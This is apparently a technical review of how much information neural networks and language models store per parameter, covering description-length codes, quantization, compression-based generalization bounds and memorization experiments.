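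The code takes about 1 bit per parameter for compute-optimal models, which have the ratio of training tokens to parameters that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. The best quantization methods need up to 4 bits per parameter to keep the drop in performance small. Among models with the same loss, the larger ones had shorter codes. With 16-bit weights, a code of 1 bit per parameter is a sixteenth of the nominal capacity. However, the code describes the student, a different network whose loss is similar to the teacher's. If the teacher contained a computation that hardly ever affected its output, the student might lack it.

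### A two-part code for redundant parameters

Neural networks are not regular, since many weight settings can give the same predictions. Urdshals and colleagues worked out what this does to the two-part code. They measure its redundancy Rₙ, which is its excess length compared with a code built from the true distribution of the data. They prove that where a regular model needs about (d/2) log n, networks with redundant parameters have a code with

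Rₙ = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded as n grows

Here λ and m are the learning coefficient and multiplicity from the volume law. The argument has four steps.

1. **Make a grid of distributions.** Alice and Bob agree on a finite list of distributions that the network can express. Every other distribution it can express must lie within a KL divergence of ε from one on the list.
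2. **Turn volume into code length.** Each distribution on the list gets a probability equal to the share of weight space that comes within ε of it. Its code length is the negative logarithm of that share. A distribution with 10 percent of the space costs 3.3 bits, and one with 0.008 percent costs 13.6 bits.
3. **Apply the volume law.** This makes the code length λ log(1/ε) − (m − 1) log log(1/ε) plus a constant.
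4. **Choose the spacing.** The best fit to n examples already differs from the truth by about 1/n, so a grid much finer than that makes the network more expensive to describe without making the data noticeably cheaper. If the grid is g times coarser, the extra cost of the data grows in proportion to g, while the description of the network gets shorter by only λ log g. The best ε is therefore of order 1/n, and putting this into step 3 gives the result.

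The chain of ten linear layers with one weight each has a coefficient of 1/2. With a million examples, the leading term is about 10 bits, compared with 100 bits for a regular model with ten parameters. Alice saves the other 90 bits because she only has to specify the product of the weights.

The theorem shows that a short code exists, but using it would require calculating volumes in a space with as many dimensions as the network has parameters. The bounded term doesn't grow with n, but it can still be large because it may grow with the number of parameters.

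The proof assumes that the data points are independent, which Urdshals and colleagues call a severe weakness for language data. They suggest treating each full context window of text as one data point. The proof also assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, which no transformer does for human text. If the best setting falls short by 0.01 nats per data point, a billion data points add 10 million nats to the redundancy. With λ = 500, the λ log n term is only about 10,000 nats for the same data.

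### A prediction for quantization

Urdshals and colleagues also give a less formal argument about how coarsely one can round the weights of a trained network. It uses the LLC of the trained solution. If the allowed values of each weight are a distance h apart, they divide weight space into cells of volume h^d. Rounding is safe if the cell around the trained weights lies entirely inside the region where the loss rises by less than ε. The argument replaces this with a weaker condition, that the cell should have no more volume than the region. Leaving out the logarithmic factor, this means

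h^d ≤ ε^λ

The coarsest allowed spacing is therefore ε^(λ/d). The number of allowed values per weight is proportional to 1/h, so the number of bits per weight is

b* ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

A two-weight example shows what the weaker condition leaves out. Suppose the loss is w₁², so w₂ has no effect and λ is 1/2, and suppose the tolerance ε is 0.0001. The formula gives 3.3 bits per weight and a spacing of 0.1. Rounding can then move w₁ by 0.05, which raises the loss by 0.0025, or 25 times the tolerance. w₁ needs 6.6 bits and w₂ needs none, so the formula gives the right average for a code that can divide its bits unequally. A quantizer that treats all weights alike needs 6.6 bits for each, twice what the formula gives.

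### The test on Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship on the Pythia models. They rounded every weight to one of n_q − 1 evenly spaced values between −m and m, where m is now the largest allowed weight, and moved any weight outside this range to its nearest end. For each n_q they searched for the m that gave the lowest loss. The critical n_q is the smallest that keeps the rise in loss within the tolerance of 0.5 nats per token. A critical n_q of 16, for example, means the model needs about 4 bits per weight.

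They did this for checkpoints saved between steps 2,000 and 90,000 of training, and left out later ones because the original training runs seemed unstable. They also left out step 90,000 for the two models where the quantization method failed. Both the critical n_q and the estimated LLC rose over most of training, so the models became harder to compress as they learned. Straight lines fitted to the two quantities accounted for at least 98 percent of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98), but each fit covered only part of the training run and excluded checkpoints outside the linear range.

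Other kinds of compression gave weaker support:

- When m was simply the largest weight in the model, the critical n_q still rose with the LLC, but the straight lines fitted less well.
- When they replaced weight matrices with low-rank versions, models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less compression. In the largest model, the relationship flattened out late in training.
- Random noise in proportion to each weight did more damage at a higher LLC, as expected. Noise of the same size for every weight gave a less clear pattern.
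- After they removed random attention heads and retrained, the loss curves were too uneven for them to compare critical values with the LLC.

Urdshals and colleagues treat the close fit for quantization as an independent check on their LLC estimates. But any two quantities that rise smoothly during training will be strongly correlated, and the critical n_q looks much the same plotted against the training step as against the LLC. A stronger test would compare models trained for equally long but with different LLCs.

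The fit also doesn't confirm the formula in detail. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of n_q, but the reported fits are for n_q itself. Over a narrow range, both can look straight. The formula also predicts far too few bits. With an LLC of 500, the 6.9 billion parameters of the largest model and a tolerance of 0.5, it gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, while a quantizer of this kind needs at least one. Either the LLC estimates are much too low or the terms the formula leaves out are much larger than the one it keeps.

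Ordinary curvature might explain the correlation without the volume law. Small rounding errors raise the loss roughly in proportion to the sum of the curvatures. The LLC estimate also grows with this sum when the sampling pulls the weights strongly back toward their trained values. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) note that earlier work on models of this size had not separated the LLC estimate from curvature. They found that standard sampling in Pythia-1B moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions. If the pull is strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflects only the pull.

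The tolerance limits what the study can show about unused capacity. If quantization destroyed a computation that lowers the average loss by only 0.001 nats, the critical n_q would hardly change. If the formula holds over this range, tightening the tolerance from 0.5 to 0.000001 nats multiplies the number of bits by 20. A model that looks very compressible at 0.5 nats may therefore contain many small computations that only a much longer description would preserve.

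### Why compression gives only upper bounds

If a compressor shrinks a network to a billion bits, the shortest description of the network is at most that long, and a better compressor might produce a shorter one. The length of the shortest program that outputs the network is called its Kolmogorov complexity, and no general method can calculate it. Finzi and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that, in any given formal system, no proof can show that a particular string's Kolmogorov complexity is above a certain limit, often no more than a few thousand bits. So nobody can prove that a particular trained network needs billions of bits.

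The length of the shortest program may also be a poor measure of how much of its capacity a network uses. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and a learning algorithm. Its trained weights take up megabytes, but the rules, the algorithm and the random seeds make a very short description of them. Recreating the network from that description would mean repeating thousands of hours of computation on specialized chips. Finzi and colleagues therefore limit the computation that a description may require, so the length of the shortest description depends on the limit.

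Researchers can put a lower bound on the length of a network's description when they randomize the training data themselves. Blier and Ollivier show that there are too few short programs to compress most sets of random labels. For 50,000 random labels in ten classes, the chance that any code saves more than 20 bits is about one in 500,000. A network that reproduces all of these labels from the images therefore almost certainly can't be described in much less than 166,000 bits, even to someone who has the images. Researchers can't get the same guarantee from ordinary text, because nobody knows how much of it is random.

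## What do compression-based generalization bounds show?

A generalization bound is an upper limit on the error a trained network will make on new data, calculated from its error on the training data. One kind also uses the network's description length. If a network fits many examples and has a short description, it probably does about as well on new examples from the same source. To prove such a bound for a large network, researchers usually have to find a short description that works almost as well as the network, and that description is evidence about how much of the network's capacity is in use.

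### Deriving the simplest bound

A classifier's training error is the fraction of the n training examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the fraction of all possible examples it would get wrong. If someone picks the classifier before drawing the examples, the training error estimates the true error as an opinion poll estimates a vote. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the training error falls below the true error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). With 10,000 examples, the shortfall is less than about 1.2 percentage points with at least 95 percent probability.

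This argument fails for a trained network, because training picks the network after seeing the examples. Among many possible networks, some will fit the examples by luck. The solution is to prove a limit that holds for all possible networks at once:

1. Before seeing the data, fix a code that gives each possible network its own string of bits, with no string being the start of another. If K is the length of a network's string, the values of 2^(−K) for all the networks add up to at most 1.
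2. Choose a total failure probability δ, such as 0.05, and give each network the share δ·2^(−K).
3. Set e^(−2nt²) equal to this share and solve for t.
4. Add up the failure probabilities of all the networks. The total is at most δ.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

and this includes whichever network training picks. When K is large, ln(1/δ) hardly matters, and the gap depends on the number of bits of description per training example. One bit per example allows a gap of 59 percentage points, 0.1 bits allows 19, and 0.01 bits allows 6.

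A bound is vacuous if it is no lower than the error rate of random guessing. Older bounds, which depend on the number of parameters or the size of the weights, are usually vacuous for large networks. The same architectures can fit randomly labeled data perfectly, so a useful bound has to distinguish the networks that training finds on real data from the others the architecture can express.

### The ImageNet calculation

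ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, so random guessing is wrong 99.9 percent of the time. For a network with a description of 30 KiB, or 245,760 bits, the formula allows a gap of about 27 percentage points between training error and true error. If the network's training error is 10 percent, its true error is at most 37 percent. If the description is ten times as long, the gap grows by a factor of √10 to about 84 points, and the bound rises to 94 percent.

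Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) suggested the 30 KiB figure as a target in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, which gave the first non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet. They compressed MobileNet, a small network, from 5.93 MiB to 452 KiB by pruning two thirds of its weights and rounding the rest to a short list of values.

They then used a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network. It replaces K ln 2 with the KL divergence, in nats, between this distribution and one chosen before seeing the data. Weights that tolerate noise need fewer bits, as in the variational code. Adding noise to the remaining weights reduced the effective size to 350 KiB.

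The noisy network had a training error of 35 percent. At 350 KiB, the square-root formula would add 91 percentage points, and the total of 126 percent would be useless as a bound. Zhou and colleagues used a form of the bound by Olivier Catoni, which is tighter when the description is long compared with the data, and got an error bound of 96.5 percent. When the network could name five classes per image, the bound was 89 percent, while random guessing would have an error of 99.5 percent. Both bounds are far above the actual error. The pruned network got only about 40 percent of validation images wrong when it named one class per image.

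The method worked better on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. A network with an effective size of 6.23 KiB had an error bound of 46 percent, compared with a 90 percent error for guessing. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy had already obtained non-vacuous bounds on MNIST by retraining networks to lower the bound. In 2018, according to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), Sanjeev Arora and colleagues measured how well each layer withstands perturbations and used this to limit the network's description length. Zhou and colleagues list the resulting bounds as vacuous on MNIST and ImageNet.

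Compression bounds are mainly useful as evidence that compressibility helps explain why networks generalize, which is how Zhou and colleagues present theirs. They are less useful for estimating a network's error, because researchers can measure that on held-out images. With 50,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about half a percentage point.

### Bounds for language models

Language models pose two further problems. Their loss has no upper limit, and the tokens in a text are not independent. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) addresses the first by mixing the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing over all V tokens in the vocabulary, which caps the loss at log₂(V/α). For GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens, the cap is about 19 bits if α is 0.1. The cap matters because the square-root term in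 the bound is multiplied by the range of possible losses.

Lotfi and colleagues treated each document as one example so that the examples would be independent. There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the model needed a very short description. They started with random weights that a seed can reproduce, and trained only a small set of numbers that determine low-rank updates to some of the weight matrices. For a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The same architecture trained normally had a vacuous bound of 70.76, although it predicted new text much better (4.35 bits per token, against 10.53 for the compressed model). The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text.

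A second paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), counts every token as an example. At each position, it compares the actual loss with the expected loss given the preceding text. The expected difference is zero whatever came before, so Azuma's inequality can replace Hoeffding's. With so many more examples, ordinary quantization compressed the model enough. The bound for GPT-2 small fell to 7.61 bits per token, and the quantized model wrote fluent text. The best bound for simple models based on counts of short token sequences was 10.5, so the result reflects more than word frequencies.

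The researchers also calculated bounds for quantized LLaMA 2 models on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The table shows their bounds on how often each model's top guess for the next token is wrong. The third column shows the approximate gap that the simple formula gives for each model's size.

| Model | Bits per weight | Gap due to size (points) | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | 2 | 6 | 47.6% |
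| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | 4 | 9 | 47.6% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 | 20 | 56.2% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion parameters | 4 | 28 | 62.5% |

The larger model fits the data better but has worse bounds because its description is ten times as long. These bounds cover less than the ones for images. They limit the average error on newly sampled next tokens for the contexts in the dataset, but not the error on new contexts.

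With this much text, a bound can be non-vacuous without any compression. At 16 bits per weight, the 7-billion-parameter model would have a gap of about 18 points, which still leaves the bound far below the 99.99 percent error of guessing. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have a gap of only about 8 points, even at 32 bits per weight. A bound this tight would hold even if the model used all of its nominal capacity, so we have to look for evidence of unused capacity in the length of the description instead of the bound.

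### Compute-optimal models

Compression matters more for compute-optimal models, which get only about 20 training tokens per parameter. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the bounds for these models by accounting for how much the loss varies. They found that the information a model can absorb grows more slowly than its capacity, so larger models should be easier to quantize and have smaller generalization gaps.

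The requential code of Qiu and colleagues gives stronger evidence because it is a valid code for a network, though for the student instead of the teacher. They use a bound of the form

true loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C

where C is approximately the number of nats of description per training token, and Σ reflects how much the loss varies. With 20 tokens per parameter, a description of 4 bits per parameter gives C = 0.14, and the term C ln V adds 1.5 nats for a vocabulary of GPT-2's size. At 1 bit per parameter, it adds less than 0.4 nats. The bounds from requential coding beat those from 4-bit quantization, even though Qiu and colleagues assumed that quantization did no damage.

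The code length per parameter also fell as the models grew, following a power law once the smallest models were left out. If this continues, larger compute-optimal models will need a smaller share of their nominal capacity to reach their loss. The code may overstate that share, because it includes information that the student learns and later forgets.

When the researchers trained a model on the same 100 million tokens many times, the bound was best after about one pass through the data. After that, the training loss kept falling, but the model's description grew faster, so the bound got worse.

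### Bounds for fine-tuning

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculated bounds for a kind of fine-tuning in which a model attempts problems and a program checks the answers. They trained a teacher and then a student with 3,984 trainable numbers, using TinyLoRA. Both started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They rounded each of the student's trainable numbers to one of five values, so the update took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits in the four subjects they tested.

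The mathematics update took 7,726 bits and there were 456,285 problems, so the simple formula gives a gap of about 8 points. The full bound adds penalties for sampling the answers and for checking only some of the problems. Across the four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's.

These descriptions are short because they leave out the base model, so they don't show how much of the 4 billion parameters is in use. The bound also assumes that the base model was fixed before the training problems were drawn. That assumption fails if pre-training included the same problems, which is a real possibility because many come from public datasets.

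### Bounds for unmodified networks

A guarantee for a compressed network does not automatically apply to the original, since the two may behave differently on new data. One solution is to measure the difference in their loss and add it to the bound. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) does this for a simplified model that uses only P of m possible concepts. It replaces K ln 2 with P ln(em/P), which is enough to specify the concepts used. For 1,000 concepts out of 16,000, this is about 5,400 bits, which covers the choice of concepts but not the information in the weights.

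Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, try to avoid compression. They divide the possible images into 200 regions and calculate a bound on test error from the number of training images in each. For 30 ImageNet networks with up to 645 million parameters, they report bounds of 40 to 56 percent with randomly chosen regions, and mostly lower bounds with better-chosen regions. The networks' test errors were 12 to 30 percent.

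Without some further condition, these bounds are not guarantees for trained networks. With random regions, each bound is the network's training error plus 36.65 percentage points. A network that memorized the training images and got all other images wrong would therefore have a bound of 36.65 percent but a true error near 100 percent. This contradicts the theorem, which is supposed to cover networks that depend on the training images. Even if the bounds were valid, they would not show how much capacity is in use, because they contain no description length.

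### What a short description implies

When a compressed network performs nearly as well as the original, that level of average performance requires no more bits than the compressed version has. The 350 KiB version of MobileNet is about 6 percent of the original size. The other 94 percent is unused in this sense, if we accept the difference in performance between the two.

A bound limits only average error, so the compressed network may lack rare abilities that the original had. Even a guarantee of 99 percent accuracy allows any behavior on one input in a hundred, and no bound of this kind can rule out hidden computation that responds only to inputs outside the training distribution.

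To test what compression removes first, Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences that were either generated by short formulas or random. As they quantized the weights more coarsely, the models lost the random sequences much sooner than the formula-generated ones. A compressed model may therefore lose isolated facts but keep general patterns that account for most of its performance.

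### What a loose bound implies

A loose bound does not show that a network uses its capacity, because the looseness may come from a poor compression method, too few examples, or the inequality itself. For example, the bound for GPT-2 small fell from 12.12 to 7.61 bits per token when researchers counted tokens instead of documents and used milder compression. This drop came from changing the analysis, so it reveals little about how much capacity the architecture uses.

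Overfitting is better evidence that capacity is in use. If we solve the simple bound for K, we get

K ≥ (2n × gap² − ln(1/δ))/ln 2

where the gap is the true error minus the training error. A large vision transformer in Than and Phan's comparison, with 304 million parameters, had a training error of 3.5 percent and a test error of 20.3 percent. Treating the test error as the true error, the network needs at least 105,000 bits, or about 13 KiB, under any code fixed before seeing the data (with 95 percent confidence). Its nominal capacity at 32 bits per parameter is nearly 10 billion bits, so this lower limit leaves almost everything open.

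Zhou and colleagues proved a related result and tested it on CIFAR-10. They replaced varying shares of the labels with random ones and trained a network on each version until it fitted every label. Every network, even the one trained on completely random labels, kept almost all its training accuracy when half its weights were removed. With further pruning, training accuracy fell faster for networks trained on more random labels. A language model that sees each training token only once usually has almost no gap between training loss and test loss, so this method gives a lower limit close to zero on the capacity the model uses.

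## How many bits can each parameter store?

Overfitting gives only a weak lower limit on how much data a network can store. The vision transformer with 304 million parameters needed at least 105,000 bits, or about 0.0003 bits per parameter. Training networks on random data and measuring how much they memorize gives figures thousands of times higher.

### Why random data give a clean measurement

A model may have a low loss on a text because it stored that text or because it learned patterns that also hold for other texts. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly answers what 2¹⁰⁰ is. The model could have memorized the 31-digit number or calculated it.

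Random data has no patterns that would let a model infer tokens it hasn't seen. Suppose a program picks every token independently, with equal chances, from a vocabulary of 2,048. A model that has not seen the resulting sequences can do no better than give each token a probability of 1/2,048, so each token takes 11 bits to encode. A sequence of 64 tokens then takes 704 bits, and 1,000 such sequences take 704,000. If a model trained on these sequences can encode them in 200,000 bits, its weights must hold at least 504,000 bits of information about them. The weights might hold more, since some of what they store about the sequences might not improve the predictions.

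### Filling a network to its limit

Morris and colleagues used this to measure the capacity of small transformers with the GPT-2 architecture:

1. Generate a dataset of random 64-token sequences and calculate its information content, at 704 bits per sequence.
2. Train a new model on the dataset for a million steps, with 2,048 sequences in each step.
3. Add up the trained model's losses on the dataset, in bits. This is the length of the dataset's code under the model.
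4. Subtract the code length from the information content to get the number of bits memorized.
5. Repeat with larger and larger datasets, and take the highest number of bits memorized as the model's capacity.

Models memorized small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the number of bits memorized leveled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters memorized at most 25.1 million bits, the content of about 35,700 sequences. When it trained on more sequences than that, it stored about the same total, so it stored less about each one.

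The plateau rose in proportion to the number of parameters, by about 3.6 bits for each one. Morris and colleagues checked this by predicting how much a model with about 690,000 parameters would store from a dataset of 4,096 sequences of 256 tokens, which contained 11.5 million bits. They predicted 2.45 million bits, and the model stored 2.44 million.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter summarizes results that vary somewhat between models. The table shows the result for each combination of depth and width, with weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format.

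| Layers | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.74 | 3.61 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 3.94 | 3.89 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 3.37 | 3.39 | 3.53 | 3.51 |
| 8 | 2.86 | 3.19 | 3.49 | 3.65 |

The mean is 3.51 bits per parameter, and 14 of the 16 values lie between 3.19 and 3.94. The two lowest values belong to the widest one-layer model and the narrowest eight-layer model, so models with extreme shapes may store less per parameter.

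All of these are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most. It also needs enough steps to store the data. In a million steps, the model trains on each sequence about 57,000 times when there are 35,700 sequences, but only 256 times when there are 8 million. In the larger case, the total stored was still below the plateau when training ended.

### What doubling the precision adds

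Morris and colleagues repeated the measurements with 32-bit weights, and the mean rose from 3.51 bits per parameter in bfloat16 to 3.83. A bfloat16 number is a 32-bit number with its last 16 binary digits cut off, so the extra digits only let training set each weight more precisely. They added 0.32 bits of storage per parameter, which is 2 percent of the 16 bits added to each weight.

The likely reason is that training can store data in a digit only if the digit affects the predictions. Changing a weight's twentieth binary digit changes the output so little that the noise in training and the changes needed to store other sequences outweigh it. A network therefore stores data mostly in the leading digits of its weights.

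Nominal capacity is a poor measure of how much a network can store. The stored bits are 22 percent of nominal capacity with 16-bit weights and 12 percent with 32-bit weights, so switching to the longer format almost halves the share in use, even though the network stores slightly more.

### Memorization and generalization on real text

Real text contains patterns, so a low loss on the training set no longer proves that the model has memorized it. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the trained model with a reference model that has learned from a much larger body of text. They define unintended memorization as the information a model holds about its particular training set, beyond what it has learned about text in general. If encoding a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the trained model, the trained model has memorized 50 bits. If it takes 210 bits with the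 trained model, the measured memorization is zero.

Morris and colleagues trained models on increasingly large sets of 64-token passages from the web, with duplicates removed. Unintended memorization rose with the size of the dataset until the model's capacity was full, and then fell. The loss on new text followed a double descent, rising as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity and falling quickly once it exceeded that capacity. They suggest that a model that can no longer memorize passages one by one has to share information between them, which leads it to learn general patterns.

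Some memorization remains even then, mostly of unusual passages. In a 20-million-parameter model trained on more English text than it could memorize, 17 of the 20 most memorized passages contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. Once the dataset was large enough, the models completed unseen passages about as often as passages from the training set, so nearly all their correct completions came from generalization.

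For a model trained on ordinary text, unintended memorization is only part of what the weights hold. General patterns also take up capacity, but the comparison with the reference model removes them from the count. The fall in unintended memorization therefore does not mean that the weights store less information overall.

A network can also generalize before it is full. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo a prime. They were studying grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it learns the rule behind them. Storing the training answers for the prime 113 would take about 43,000 bits, which they estimate is the full capacity of a model with 55,000 parameters. Yet across the primes they tested, some models with more than enough capacity to store their training answers learned the rule without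 memorizing the answers first.

Song and Ye explain this by noting that larger models memorize faster, and that grokking begins at roughly the size where memorizing becomes faster than finding the rule. They also found that the time a model needs to memorize random data depends mainly on what share of its capacity the data would fill. According to their fitted curve, filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes through the data, and filling half takes about 3,100. Training may therefore leave capacity empty because the last part takes so long to fill.

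### Storing facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can store. They invented millions of people, each with a random name, birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They used a program to turn these details into short English biographies, then trained models from scratch on the biographies.

The attributes of one person contain 47.6 bits. With 10 million people drawn from 160 million possible names, knowing which names occur adds about 4 bits per person, which brings the total for the dataset to 516 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li measure how much of this a model has learned by adding up its loss on the names and attributes, leaving out the stock phrases around them.

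GPT-2 models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters peaked at about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits, the 10 million biographies would fill a model with 258 million parameters. The models could also use the facts, for example to answer questions about a person's birthday after some fine-tuning.

This result required 1,000 exposures, meaning that each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in different words. With 100 exposures, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. The architecture hardly mattered after 1,000 exposures, and even models without MLP layers stored close to 2 bits per parameter. It mattered more after 100 exposures, when the LLaMA and Mistral architectures stored less than GPT-2 by a factor of 1.3 because they use a type of MLP that is harder to train. Removing the MLPs reduced the amount stored by a factor of more than 1.5.

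Useless text in the training data can reduce the figure much further. When it made up seven eighths of the tokens, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures as they did without it. Adding a special token to the start of the useful text raised this to half. The parameters had room for the facts in both cases, but the models learned far fewer of them without the token.

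Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the trained weights. At 8 bits per weight, the models still stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, a quarter of their nominal capacity. At 4 bits per weight, they stored only 0.7 bits per parameter. So a network can need more than 4 bits per weight to store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, at least with this rounding method. This is probably because each fact depends on many weights, whose rounding errors add up.

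### Could better training store much more?

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned their settings too little. They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could perfectly learn a set of random facts, each linking two entities by a relation such as "capital of". They tuned the training settings extensively and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. When they tuned just the learning rate and batch size, it grew much faster, roughly as the number of facts to the power 0.75.

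When all parameters are counted, the models trained on the six largest datasets stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, and the figure seemed to be leveling off. Logarithmic growth suggests an enormous capacity because it leaves out the table of token vectors, which contains most of the parameters. Each entity in these experiments has its own token, and the model learns a vector for each token. In the largest experiment, a model of width 19 learned 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, and those facts contain about 700,000 bits. The table had about 316,000 parameters, and the rest of the model had 4,617. If those 4,617 held all the facts, each would have to store about 150 bits, several times more than fit into a 32-bit number. Including the table brings the figure down to about 2.2 bits per parameter.

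In theory, each parameter can seemingly store more, but only if it has many more digits of precision. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer can memorize N facts with roughly √N parameters. A million random yes-or-no facts contain a million bits, so a network that stores them in about a thousand parameters needs about a thousand binary digits per parameter, whereas training in practice barely benefits from more than 16.

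### Why the figures differ

Two experiments gave lower figures. Song and Ye measured 0.785 bits per parameter in transformers with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, using random four-token inputs with random labels. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) reports about 0.5 bits per parameter with one layer and 1 bit with 12 layers, using 100,000 random sequences of 100 binary digits, some of which appeared far more often than others.

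| Study | What the model memorizes | Times it sees each item | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Sequences of 64 tokens | About 57,000 (6.9-million-parameter model at capacity) | 3.5 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Facts with one token per entity | Up to 40,000 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies | 1,000 | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies | 100 | 1 |
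| Nguyen and colleagues | Sequences of 100 binary digits | From about 40 to 4 million (12 layers) | 1 |
| Song and Ye | Labels for random inputs | Up to 5,000 | 0.8 |

Repetition explains part of the spread. In the 12-layer models of Nguyen and colleagues, the rarest sequences appeared only about 40 times, and the loss was still falling slowly when training ended.

Measured capacity also depends on the training method. Song and Ye used strong weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Both make memorization harder. These settings suit their study of grokking, but they probably lead to an underestimate of how much the architecture could store.

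The studies also count different things. Morris and colleagues count savings on every token of a sequence, including sequences that a model has only partly learned. Song and Ye count only the label, although the network also has to tell thousands of random inputs apart. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the capacity used for the wording of the biographies. Nguyen and colleagues count all 100 bits of a sequence once a model predicts 90 percent of its digits correctly, and none before that. A model that predicts each digit with 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time saves only about 53 bits, so this rule overcounts some sequences and ignores others.

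The experiments differ in several of these ways at once, so they don't show how much each difference contributes. In all of them, capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters and, after long training, reaches a few bits per parameter. The small adapters that engineers add to frozen models also fit this range, with 2 bits per parameter in one test in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026).

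### Inferring a model's size from what it knows

If knowledge takes up parameters, how much a model knows should give a clue to its size, which companies often keep secret. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, including questions about the founding years of little-known institutions. A model can't work out the answers by reasoning, so it can answer correctly only if it has stored them.

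Li tested 93 open models of known size and found that accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The method uses this trend to estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy, without using a figure for bits per parameter. When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of two.

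The estimates are much less reliable for closed models. A 5-point increase in accuracy doubles the estimated size, so anything else that affects accuracy can change the estimate greatly. Claude Opus 4.5 is estimated at 892 billion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the lower estimate to the later model's more frequent refusals to answer. Only a few open models have a trillion parameters or more, so the line is based on little data at the sizes of most interest.

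The scoring also affects the estimates. The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that about 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the scoring penalized wrong answers but rounded negative totals up to zero, which inflated small models' scores. After they corrected both problems, the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

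In both analyses, open models from 2026 recall obscure facts no better than models of the same size from 2023, although newer models do much better on tests of reasoning. We would expect this if facts take up a fixed number of bits that better training methods can't reduce. But it doesn't show that the models are full. Li found that recall depends heavily on how often a fact appears on the web, so a model may lack a fact because it was rare in the training data.

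### What the figure means for a model with 8 billion parameters

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is about 22 percent of the size of its 16-gigabyte bfloat16 weight file. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found for facts, it can store 2 gigabytes, or 12.5 percent of the file size. Both figures are extrapolations, because the random-data experiments used models with at most 20 million parameters and the biography experiments used models with up to about 500 million.

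When a model reaches the plateau on random data, more than 12 of the 16 bits in each parameter, or 78 percent, are still not counted as memorized data. Training could not use them to store more. If it could, the model would go on memorizing as the dataset grows. Instead, new sequences compete with old ones for the same few bits. When Nguyen and colleagues switched their models to a new set of sequences halfway through training, the models learned the new set and lost the old one.

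Part of the 78 percent only distinguishes between weight settings that compute the same function, such as a ReLU unit before and after rescaling. Another part is digits too fine to affect the predictions, left over from the random starting weights and randomness in training. A person could hide a message in those digits by editing the file, but the network couldn't compute with the message because its output hardly depends on those digits.

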